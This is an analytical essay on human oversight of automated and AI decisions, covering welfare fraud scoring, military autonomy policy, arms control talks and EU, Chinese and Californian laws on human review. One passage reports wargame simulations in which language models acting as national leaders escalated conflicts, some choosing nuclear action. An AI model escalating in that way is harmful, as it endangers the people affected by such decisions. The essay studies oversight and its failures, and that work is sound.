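In the Netherlands, officials made the final decisions on childcare benefits but still wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The tax authority used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these officials received no explanation of why an application had scored high. The model also used lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority found unlawful and discriminatory in 2020.

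In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the officials had formal authority, but the model had much of the real authority over whom they suspected. An official who knows only that a computer has flagged a family as risky is likely to read an ordinary paperwork error as a sign of fraud.

Officials and courts also caused harm by reading the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit over a small failure, such as not proving they had paid their own share of the childcare costs. A family could lose €10,000 over a missing €500. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, legislators, civil servants and judges.

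Here too, officials had a financial reason to find fraud, since Amnesty says the anti-fraud work had to recover enough money to pay for itself. As in Australia, the pressure came from within the government, and neither case gives much support to the idea that agencies automated because others had.

The reversal came from parents' lawyers, journalists, a few persistent members of parliament and, in October 2019, the highest administrative court, which abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Voters and courts can therefore partly substitute for the discipline that bankruptcy imposes on firms, but they took at least about five years in the Netherlands and about three in Australia.

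### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister who would run public procurement and rid it of corruption. Taken literally, this would be one of the largest transfers of authority to an AI by any government, since a procurement minister influences who receives state contracts.

The legal change was much smaller. A presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. Diella had begun earlier that year as an assistant that helped citizens use a government website. When Diella was appointed, Reuters reported that the government had given no details of human oversight or protection against manipulation.

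An auditor checking whether authority moved to the system would need to know who writes the tender conditions, whether an official can change the system's ranking of bids, and whose signature makes a contract binding. Rama's announcement did not answer these questions. It fits ceremonial adoption better than a real transfer of authority. Albania wants to join the European Union, which has long pressed it to reduce corruption, and an incorruptible minister is an attractive way to show the EU that it is responding.

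Software could still reduce corruption by applying the same rules to every bid, but the people who choose the rules and maintain the system would keep considerable power. In December 2025 prosecutors placed the head of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders.

### The security dilemma

Armed forces face stronger pressure, because a state that falls behind may lose a war. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis describes how one state's efforts to protect itself can make others less safe. Even if neither country wants a war, country A may buy autonomous drones to defend its border, and country B may then fear an attack and buy its own, which seems to confirm A's original fear.

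Jervis argues that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when offensive and defensive weapons look alike. Autonomy makes the second problem worse. A rival can count drones by satellite, but it cannot see whether their software waits for an operator's approval, and an update could change that overnight.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares verifying limits on military AI with verifying a nuclear treaty that banned one Soviet missile but not another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable test exists for AI, and methods for examining a model's inner workings are not yet reliable enough for rivals to accept the result.

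Each side may therefore assume the worst about the other, much as a false rumour of automation was enough to make both lenders automate in the earlier lending game. However, a wrong guess about an enemy can do far more harm than one about a competitor.

### When a faster machine has to be matched

In September 2026, General Dan Caine, the highest-ranking US officer, said that advantage will go to the side that can "see first", "understand first", "decide first" and "act first" (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). If he is right, whenever one side gets faster, the other has a reason to remove a human step.

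The argument for autonomous decisions is convincing for missile defence. A missile detected 27 kilometres away and travelling at 900 metres a second arrives in 30 seconds. A crew that needs 20 seconds to approve each interception could stop one missile but not ten that arrive together. As in the fastest financial markets, a person can set the rules beforehand but can't approve each action.

Most military decisions allow more time. A commander planning to strike a bridge may have hours or days, and ten minutes of checking seldom gives the enemy a chance to respond. A force can also collect information faster and still leave the decision to a person. Caine's four verbs cover both collecting information and deciding, and only the third necessarily concerns authority.

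His example from Ukraine involves a different pressure. Some small drones there use AI to keep flying towards a target after jamming has cut the link to their operator. However quickly the operator could have decided, they can no longer control the drone. The software takes over only the last part of the attack if the operator had already chosen the target, but it takes over a much more important decision if it has to find a new one.

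Acting first can also be a mistake. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which five language models played national leaders. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most of them chose violent or nuclear action in rare cases. These models are several generations old, and a later test of 12 newer ones, also since superseded, found similar problems. The simulations are weak evidence about how a current military system would behave, but they show why speed is a poor measure of the quality of a decision that may start a war.

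### What the American directive requires

US policy on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each attack. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, says that weapons must be designed so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

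A commander could exercise judgment by approving every target, or by deciding to release a weapon in a certain area for an hour. The directive permits both if senior officials consider the level of judgment appropriate. It also requires a weapon to stop or request more instructions if it can't finish an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces can use them. There are several exemptions:

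- weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected
- supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming weapons and other objects, rather than people
- systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects

The exemption for supervised defence covers the case where speed is the strongest argument for autonomy. The Congressional Research Service notes that the deputy secretary of defense may also waive the senior review for an urgent military need. A rival's sudden advance could easily count as such a need, so the review is easiest to waive when competitive pressure is greatest.

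The directive's central phrase dates from 2012 and did not change in the 2023 revision, according to an annotated copy by the think tank CNAS (2023). A Department of Defense official called the update "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized it for leaving the old ambiguities in place. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) still treats the directive as current policy and notes that the phrase lacks a clear definition. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) says that even "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning.

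This makes it hard to tell whether the United States has given up any human control. The country stated its intention to keep human judgment before the current race began, which is the kind of evidence needed to tell. But officials could accept much less human judgment than they did in 2012 without changing the wording of that statement.

A draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June 2026 would make the requirement more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the military would have to record how the system chose targets. These are mostly conditions for a human on the loop. The bill would also forbid AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy elsewhere. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon had proposed cutting its testing office's budget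 by two thirds, although the bill would make that office responsible for showing that these weapons work as intended.

### From Replicator to an Autonomous Warfare Command

American officials openly describe autonomous weapons as a response to China. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous vehicles within two years. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) describes the plan's purpose as keeping pace with China. Officials insisted that people would always be in control, but outside experts expected faster data processing to reduce people to supervisors. According to press reports in 2025, hundreds of the vehicles had been delivered by the deadline.

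In June 2026 President Trump ordered the US armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). A month later the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, put a single manager in charge of unmanned systems (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026). By then, a Senate committee's draft bill had already called for a command devoted to robotics and autonomous systems.

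On September 30, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the U.S. military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service would add its own component.

A memo of November 30 set the deadlines, which Vincent (2026) describes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

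| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services to create robotics careers | December 4, 2026 |
| Confer with Congress on the command's powers | December 31, 2026 |
| Nominate a commander | January 7, 2027 |
| Begin initial operations | October 1, 2027 |

A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. The memo says that if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

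These events are good evidence that rivalry drives spending and organization, since officials named the rival in advance, but weaker evidence that it leads governments to give software authority over targets. The command's mission is to build and sustain affordable unmanned forces, and a drone may have a remote pilot who chooses every target. The United States could buy a million such drones without letting software decide whom to attack. However, it would need many pilots, and a shortage of them could become a reason to let one person supervise a swarm.

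### Approving targets faster than anyone can check them

Human approval can also lose its value even if a person still formally decides on every strike. On September 16, 2026, the day of Caine's speech, a human rights commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval might not ensure control, because AI that identifies and recommends targets leaves less time to intervene.

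Suppose 20 analysts each work ten hours a day checking proposed targets. If they receive 50 a day, they can spend four hours on each. If new software proposes 1,000, they have 12 minutes for each, even though a person must still approve every strike. Keeping the original four hours would take 400 analysts. A commander could instead limit the number of proposals, but would then lose much of the speed the military bought the software for.

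The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) offered expert warnings rather than measurements. It lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university, and none from the armed forces. The military's own records of how analysts check targets would be better evidence, but much of that information is secret, so outsiders can seldom tell whether analysts review targets carefully or approve them with little scrutiny.

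### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

AI suppliers can also try to keep people in control. Anthropic asked for assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The government refused to let a supplier restrict it, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

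Courts have ruled differently on two designations made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

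The dispute doesn't show that the Pentagon had let Claude choose targets or planned to. The Pentagon wanted to decide the limits on Claude's use itself, and someone can believe that elected governments should set such limits without wanting fewer of them.

The breakdown between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how competition among suppliers can weaken the limits a supplier sets on use. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks in February 2026, within days of the breakdown, and said the agreement contained its own limits. A supplier that refuses certain uses may lose the contract to a rival that accepts them, just as Alder may lose borrowers to Birch. A law that bound every supplier, or the Pentagon itself, would remove that disadvantage.

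### Why armed forces may not follow their rivals

The American military is adopting AI much more slowly than its leaders' speeches suggest. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler (2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study to identify eight bottlenecks in adoption. Drawing on interviews and his own experience as an Army aviation officer, he finds that most military AI is narrow software that helps people process information, and that drones still need considerable involvement from their pilots.

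The obstacles to transferring authority to AI include military culture, slow political and bureaucratic procedures, a weakened industrial base and technical limits. Mass production of drones, for example, would require replacing Chinese components for which no substitutes yet exist. These obstacles are unrelated to any wish for human control, so they can delay the transfer but do not protect that control. Steckler expects a total war with an equal opponent to reduce most of them, though not all.

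He also reports that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran without bringing strategic success. A force that judged AI by the number of targets struck would conclude that it outperforms people, but it would find no such evidence in the number of wars won. Armed forces therefore rarely have clear proof that AI outperforms people, whereas a trading firm gets it within seconds.

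The political scientist Michael Horowitz offers a more general reason to doubt that rivals must match each other. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on its cost and on how much an organization has to change to use it. Few countries could afford aircraft carriers, and a navy that bought them also had to train pilots, reorganize its fleet and change whom it promoted. States that could not do this had other choices, such as allying with a country that had carriers or developing a way to sink them.

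A country that fears a rival's autonomous drone swarm may do better to buy jammers, nets and cheap interceptors than to build its own swarm. That response would be competitive but not imitative, and it might not transfer any authority to machines. However, Horowitz's theory suggests that cheap drones will spread more widely than aircraft carriers because they cost far less, and that how well a country uses them will depend on its ability to reorganize.

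Commanders also have their own reasons to want control, because a weapon that attacks the wrong target may kill their own soldiers or start a battle they did not choose. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. A Defense Science Board task force (2005) found that the system operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software. After such failures, officers have good reason to prefer a slower system that they understand.

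This interest is real, but it protects human control over the battle more than human approval of each shot. A commander may welcome autonomous weapons that stay within the limits she sets, and may fear defeat more than an occasional error. Steckler recommends preserving meaningful human authority partly because soldiers will not use AI they don't trust. The same reasoning will favour giving AI systems more to do if they become reliable.

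### What the November 2026 weapons conference decided

A treaty could let rival states keep people in control without fearing that the others would hand control to AI. The obvious place to negotiate one is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. At the review conference that ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, they did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

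JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though JURIST describes those states as either supporting such rules or being open to negotiating them.

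Negotiators weakened the wording in several steps. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposed protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 on Saturday morning, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. The Swiss chair called the result a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate.

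China's stated position is less clear. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A 2022 Chinese working paper described unacceptable autonomous weapons as those that, among other things, no one can stop once they are running and that learn to exceed human expectations. Hardly any military would want such a weapon, so China could support the ban and still build most of the systems its rivals fear.

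If the major powers were in a prisoner's dilemma, each should welcome a rule that bound them all. Their opposition to such a rule may mean that they expect to gain more from autonomy than they lose, or that they doubt anyone could detect cheating. The verification problem that Fujimoto and Benz describe makes doubt about detection a plausible explanation, but the United States and Russia would also have reason to cite that problem if they simply wanted the weapons.

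Rival governments have agreed to keep humans in control where faster decisions would gain them little. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries can retaliate after a nuclear attack, so neither gains much by saving the few minutes a president needs to decide. The statement includes no means of verification, but neither side has to give up something it clearly wants.

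## Laws that require human control

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, Alder and Birch each gained $2 million a year by removing their loan officers, whatever the other did, but each was $2 million worse off once both had done so. A law requiring a loan officer's approval could restore the lost profit if breaking it costs more than it earns. If the regulator catches one violator in ten each year, the fine must exceed $20 million, because a smaller fine would cost a violator less than $2 million a year on average. If it catches half of them, a fine of just over $4 million is enough.

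The law must also cover every lender that competes for the same borrowers. Market-wide trading pauses work partly because sellers cannot move to an exchange that is still open. If an online lender abroad could approve loans without an officer, Alder and Birch would both lose customers to it.

Even a law that covers every lender may only change what they compete on. If a careful reading of a file takes ten minutes and costs $8, a 30-second glance costs 40 cents. Birch could put an officer's signature on every loan, save $7.60 a case and still answer sooner than Alder. The lenders would face the same dilemma as before, with careless review in place of no review. To prevent this, the law has to require that the officer have enough time to read the file and the power to change the outcome, as well as requiring her signature.

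### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

A company may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If all of Alder's applicants consented and 2% later objected, its officers would review only that 2%.

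The word "solely" also gives companies a reason to involve a person who does very little. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) warns that most AI systems probably have some human involvement and so fall outside these protections, and that outsiders may learn almost nothing about that involvement.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) narrowed this gap in the SCHUFA ruling, *Case C‑634/21* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms, withheld the details as trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

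The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal properly, because the agency would not count as the decision-maker and the lender would not know how the agency had produced the score. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if no customer complains.

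In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at real authority rather than formal authority. But as Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the ruling depends on the German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The judgment sets no percentage for "strongly". If Alder's officers refused 60% of applicants with low scores, its lawyers could reasonably argue either way. Even a rate of 95% would not prove that the officers had stopped using their own judgment, since they might read every file and agree with the score.

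### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment and credit assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the supplier must provide such a system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
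- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarizes the duty as requiring that someone be able to override the system, not that anyone be present. Birch could therefore comply by having an officer watch while software pays out loans. Baum and Laux argue that this can be better oversight than having a person approve every case without reading it, because the Act requires oversight to be effective. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for the police and border authorities.

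Most of these duties fall on the supplier rather than the organization that uses the system. The user must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the user's explicit duties as minimal. A supplier can build a stop button, but it cannot prevent a lender from giving each officer 900 files a day. *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly criticizes the focus on suppliers for neglecting the design and working conditions that cause automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and this bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

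Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026 for uses such as lending and hiring, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, the date is now August 2, 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

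A system already on the market or in use by the relevant date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. If Birch installs its software in 2026 and Alder buys a newly released system in 2028, Article 14 will cover only Alder's. This gives lenders a reason to automate before the deadline. The exemption may not last, because suppliers update AI often and a large enough update would end it.

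### Rules in force in California and China

California requires a human decision only where a mistake could deprive someone of care. Cohen Healthcare Law's *California’s “Physicians Make Decisions Act” Regulates the Use of AI* explains that since January 1, 2025, a doctor or other qualified professional has had to review any refusal, delay or change of treatment based on medical necessity. According to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, the clinician, not the AI, must make the final decision.

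The law appears to let insurers automate approvals, which makes refusals relatively more expensive. If the clinician's review required for a refusal costs $40, an insurer saves nothing by refusing a $30 test. Insurers also cannot put off urgent requests, because the statute, as reproduced in ETO's *California SB 1120* (2024), requires a decision within 72 hours.

However, the law does not set a minimum time for a review. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed more than 300,000 refusals in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. (Cigna disputed the account.) At that speed, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. An insurer under pressure to cut costs could employ qualified doctors but give them too little time to exercise much judgment.

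China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, resembles the GDPR. When an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, Article 24 lets that person demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means.

China's internet regulator also issued "implementation opinions" on AI agents on May 8, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. Geopolitechs reports that these propose three categories of action: those a person must always control, those a user may authorize an agent to take, and those an agent may take by itself. Users would keep the final right to decide. Chinese documents of this type usually guide officials and companies rather than set penalties, so Article 24 is the firmer rule.

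| Rule | Decisions or systems covered | The person's role | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decides, or intervenes on request where an exception applies | In force |
| AI Act Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | Can understand, override and stop the system | Applies to lending and hiring from December 2, 2027 |
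| California SB 1120 | Health insurers' refusals, delays and changes of care | Makes the final decision | In force |
| China's Article 24 | Automated decisions with a major effect on someone's rights | Decides if the affected person refuses automation | In force |

### Can people do the task the law gives them?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argues that people generally cannot do what the policies ask, such as recognizing which of an algorithm's recommendations are wrong, so the policies do not help. He argues that they also do harm, because an agency can answer criticism of a faulty system by pointing to the official who reviews it, and the agency and its supplier can blame that official when something goes wrong.

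The experiments on overrides support much of the first claim. About 90% of the bail judges did worse than the software they overruled. But buyers at the car-parts retailer improved decisions about new parts because they had information the software lacked. Green's argument is therefore stronger against a general duty to catch any error than against a duty to supply particular information.

Green's second claim is harder to test, because doing so requires knowing whether an agency would have rejected the system without a promise of human oversight. Australia removed checks that officers used to make when it launched Robodebt, so governments do not always need this reassurance to adopt a bad system. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal fits his argument better, since officials kept the final decision and still wrongly accused thousands of parents.

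Wilson and colleagues make a related criticism of the phrase "human in the loop". The phrase fits early robotics, where sensors sent information to a controller, which sent instructions back to the machine. In a lending decision, information comes from many places and the result seldom returns to them. The phrase suggests that a person controls the decision when they may only be signing off on it, and companies can use it to make a product look safer than it is. Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. They do not measure how common it is, but they propose surveys and observation of reviewers at work to find out what reviewers do.

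General-purpose AI may make the reviewer's task even harder. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that an officer can sensibly check a narrow tool because its output is one input to her own analysis. When AI does the analysis, checking it properly takes the time and expertise that the AI was supposed to save.

People can check an AI's output quickly for some tasks but not others. A detective can check a suggested number plate against a photograph in seconds. If AI summarizes 10,000 messages from a suspect's phone, she can check each quotation quickly, but she would have to search the remaining messages to find out whether the summary left out one that clears him. A law could reasonably allow police to use the number plate tool with a human check but forbid them to rely on the summary alone.

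### Testing reviewers, or restricting the AI

Supporters of human oversight reply that organizations can make it effective. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's, have a manageable workload, and give reasons whether they agree or disagree. A reviewer who has to explain only her disagreements can save time by agreeing. The work also recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. These measures address known causes of poor review, but most take time, so a lender is unlikely to adopt them all if its rivals do not have to.

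*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to judge independently, rather than accepting the claim that a human is in the loop. A regulator could use planted errors, which Yin and colleagues suggest as a basis for paying reviewers. Planting errors in 5% of Alder's 2,000 applications a year would give its officers 100 test files. If they caught 60, their true detection rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. For a lender with 200 applications, the same 5% would give only ten test files, and catching six would be consistent with a true rate from about 26% to 88%.

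The regulator would also need to count the correct decisions that officers overturned. Otherwise an officer could pass by rejecting everything the software recommended.

Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed human oversight works. The public would have a chance to review the agency's case. This would be slower and more expensive than appointing a reviewer, but an agency that could not make its case would have to restrict the algorithm or do without it.

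### What courts and regulators have found

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found no good evidence that their involvement was more than symbolic, and treated the deactivations as automated decisions. Such cases depend on someone complaining, so we cannot tell from them how often human review is symbolic elsewhere.

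Compliance with New York City's law on hiring software is hard to measure. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools have had to publish a yearly bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. Some of the other 373 may have broken the law, while others may have had no such tool or decided that their recruiters still had enough discretion. A duty that depends on how much a person really decides is hard to enforce if only the employer knows how much that is.

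### Making the adopter pay for errors

Liability gives a company a reason to review decisions but lets it choose how. In the earlier example, the software erred 2% of the time, and each bad loan cost Alder $1,000 and the borrower $2,000. The officer's check became profitable once Alder had to compensate borrowers in full. Alder would then drop the check if the software's error rate fell to about 1%, whereas a law requiring the check would keep it in place however accurate the software became.

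Insurance can weaken this incentive. Suppose a policy pays the borrower's $2,000. Expected claims are $40 a case without the officer and $16 with her. If the insurer charges the same premium either way, Alder loses $5.80 a case by keeping her. If the insurer takes the whole $24 saving off the premium, Alder gains $18.20. The insurer therefore has to check whether the officer really reviews the cases, as a regulator would, but unlike a regulator, it loses its own money if it is wrong.

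Some insurers would rather not cover the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought US regulators' permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use such exclusions. An exclusion would leave Alder to pay for the errors itself, which gives it more reason to keep the officer. That incentive is weaker for a company that would go bankrupt before paying a large claim, and the people it harms may get nothing.

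Liability also depends on whether victims can prove what went wrong. A proposed EU directive would have made this easier in cases involving AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in February 2025. Wilson and colleagues note that the proposal excluded systems in which a person played a role, which would have given companies another reason to add a nominal reviewer. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* concludes that until late 2027, only contracts are likely to settle whether a company's human fallback is real.

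In Bauer's model of such contracts, a firm whose staff can still catch the AI's mistakes fails less often, so it can promise compensation more cheaply than a firm whose staff cannot. Customers can therefore use a generous promise to judge skills they cannot observe. But if a customer can prove only half of all failures, the promised payment must be twice the loss to compensate fully, and British or American courts may treat it as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. Bauer considers ten combinations of occupation and country in Britain and the United States, and only British software development and British auditing meet his conditions for full compensation. These results rest on assumed legal limits, not observed contracts. Where such promises would not work, he suggests better logs and audit trails, which make failures easier to prove.

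### What a mandate costs

A mandatory check becomes more expensive as the software improves. With the costs used earlier, Alder's loss from reviewing every loan rises from $11.90 a case at a 1% error rate to $18 if the software is perfect: $8 for the officer's time and $10 for the correct decisions she overturns. That is small compared with a car loan, and borrowers might accept it in exchange for being able to talk to a person. In bail decisions, where judges' overrides raised misconduct by about 15%, preserving human authority harms other people.

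Delay hurts a lender's competitiveness less when every lender has to wait for an officer, but borrowers still have to wait. A patient may suffer more from a slow decision than from an occasional wrong one. California limits this problem by requiring a clinician only for decisions that go against the patient.

Businesses may also move to places with weaker rules. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many people in the technology industry expected Colorado's 2024 AI law to make companies avoid the state. The law never took effect, so this prediction was not tested. Lenders would find it hard to escape such a law by moving their headquarters, because they usually have to follow the law where their borrowers live. The GDPR similarly applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. A software developer with customers everywhere can more easily stop serving one state.

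Fear of losing business can lead lawmakers to change a law even if no company moves. Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's AI law on May 14, 2026, weeks before the original was due to take effect. According to Proskauer, the new law drops requirements such as impact assessments and risk management programs but still requires human review. It applies from January 1, 2027.

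Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the change to wider worries about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's agreement to delay its own. Governments can face the same pressure as Alder, since each may hesitate to keep a strict rule while others relax theirs. A national law would end the competition between American states, but it could abolish their human review requirements as easily as extend them nationwide.
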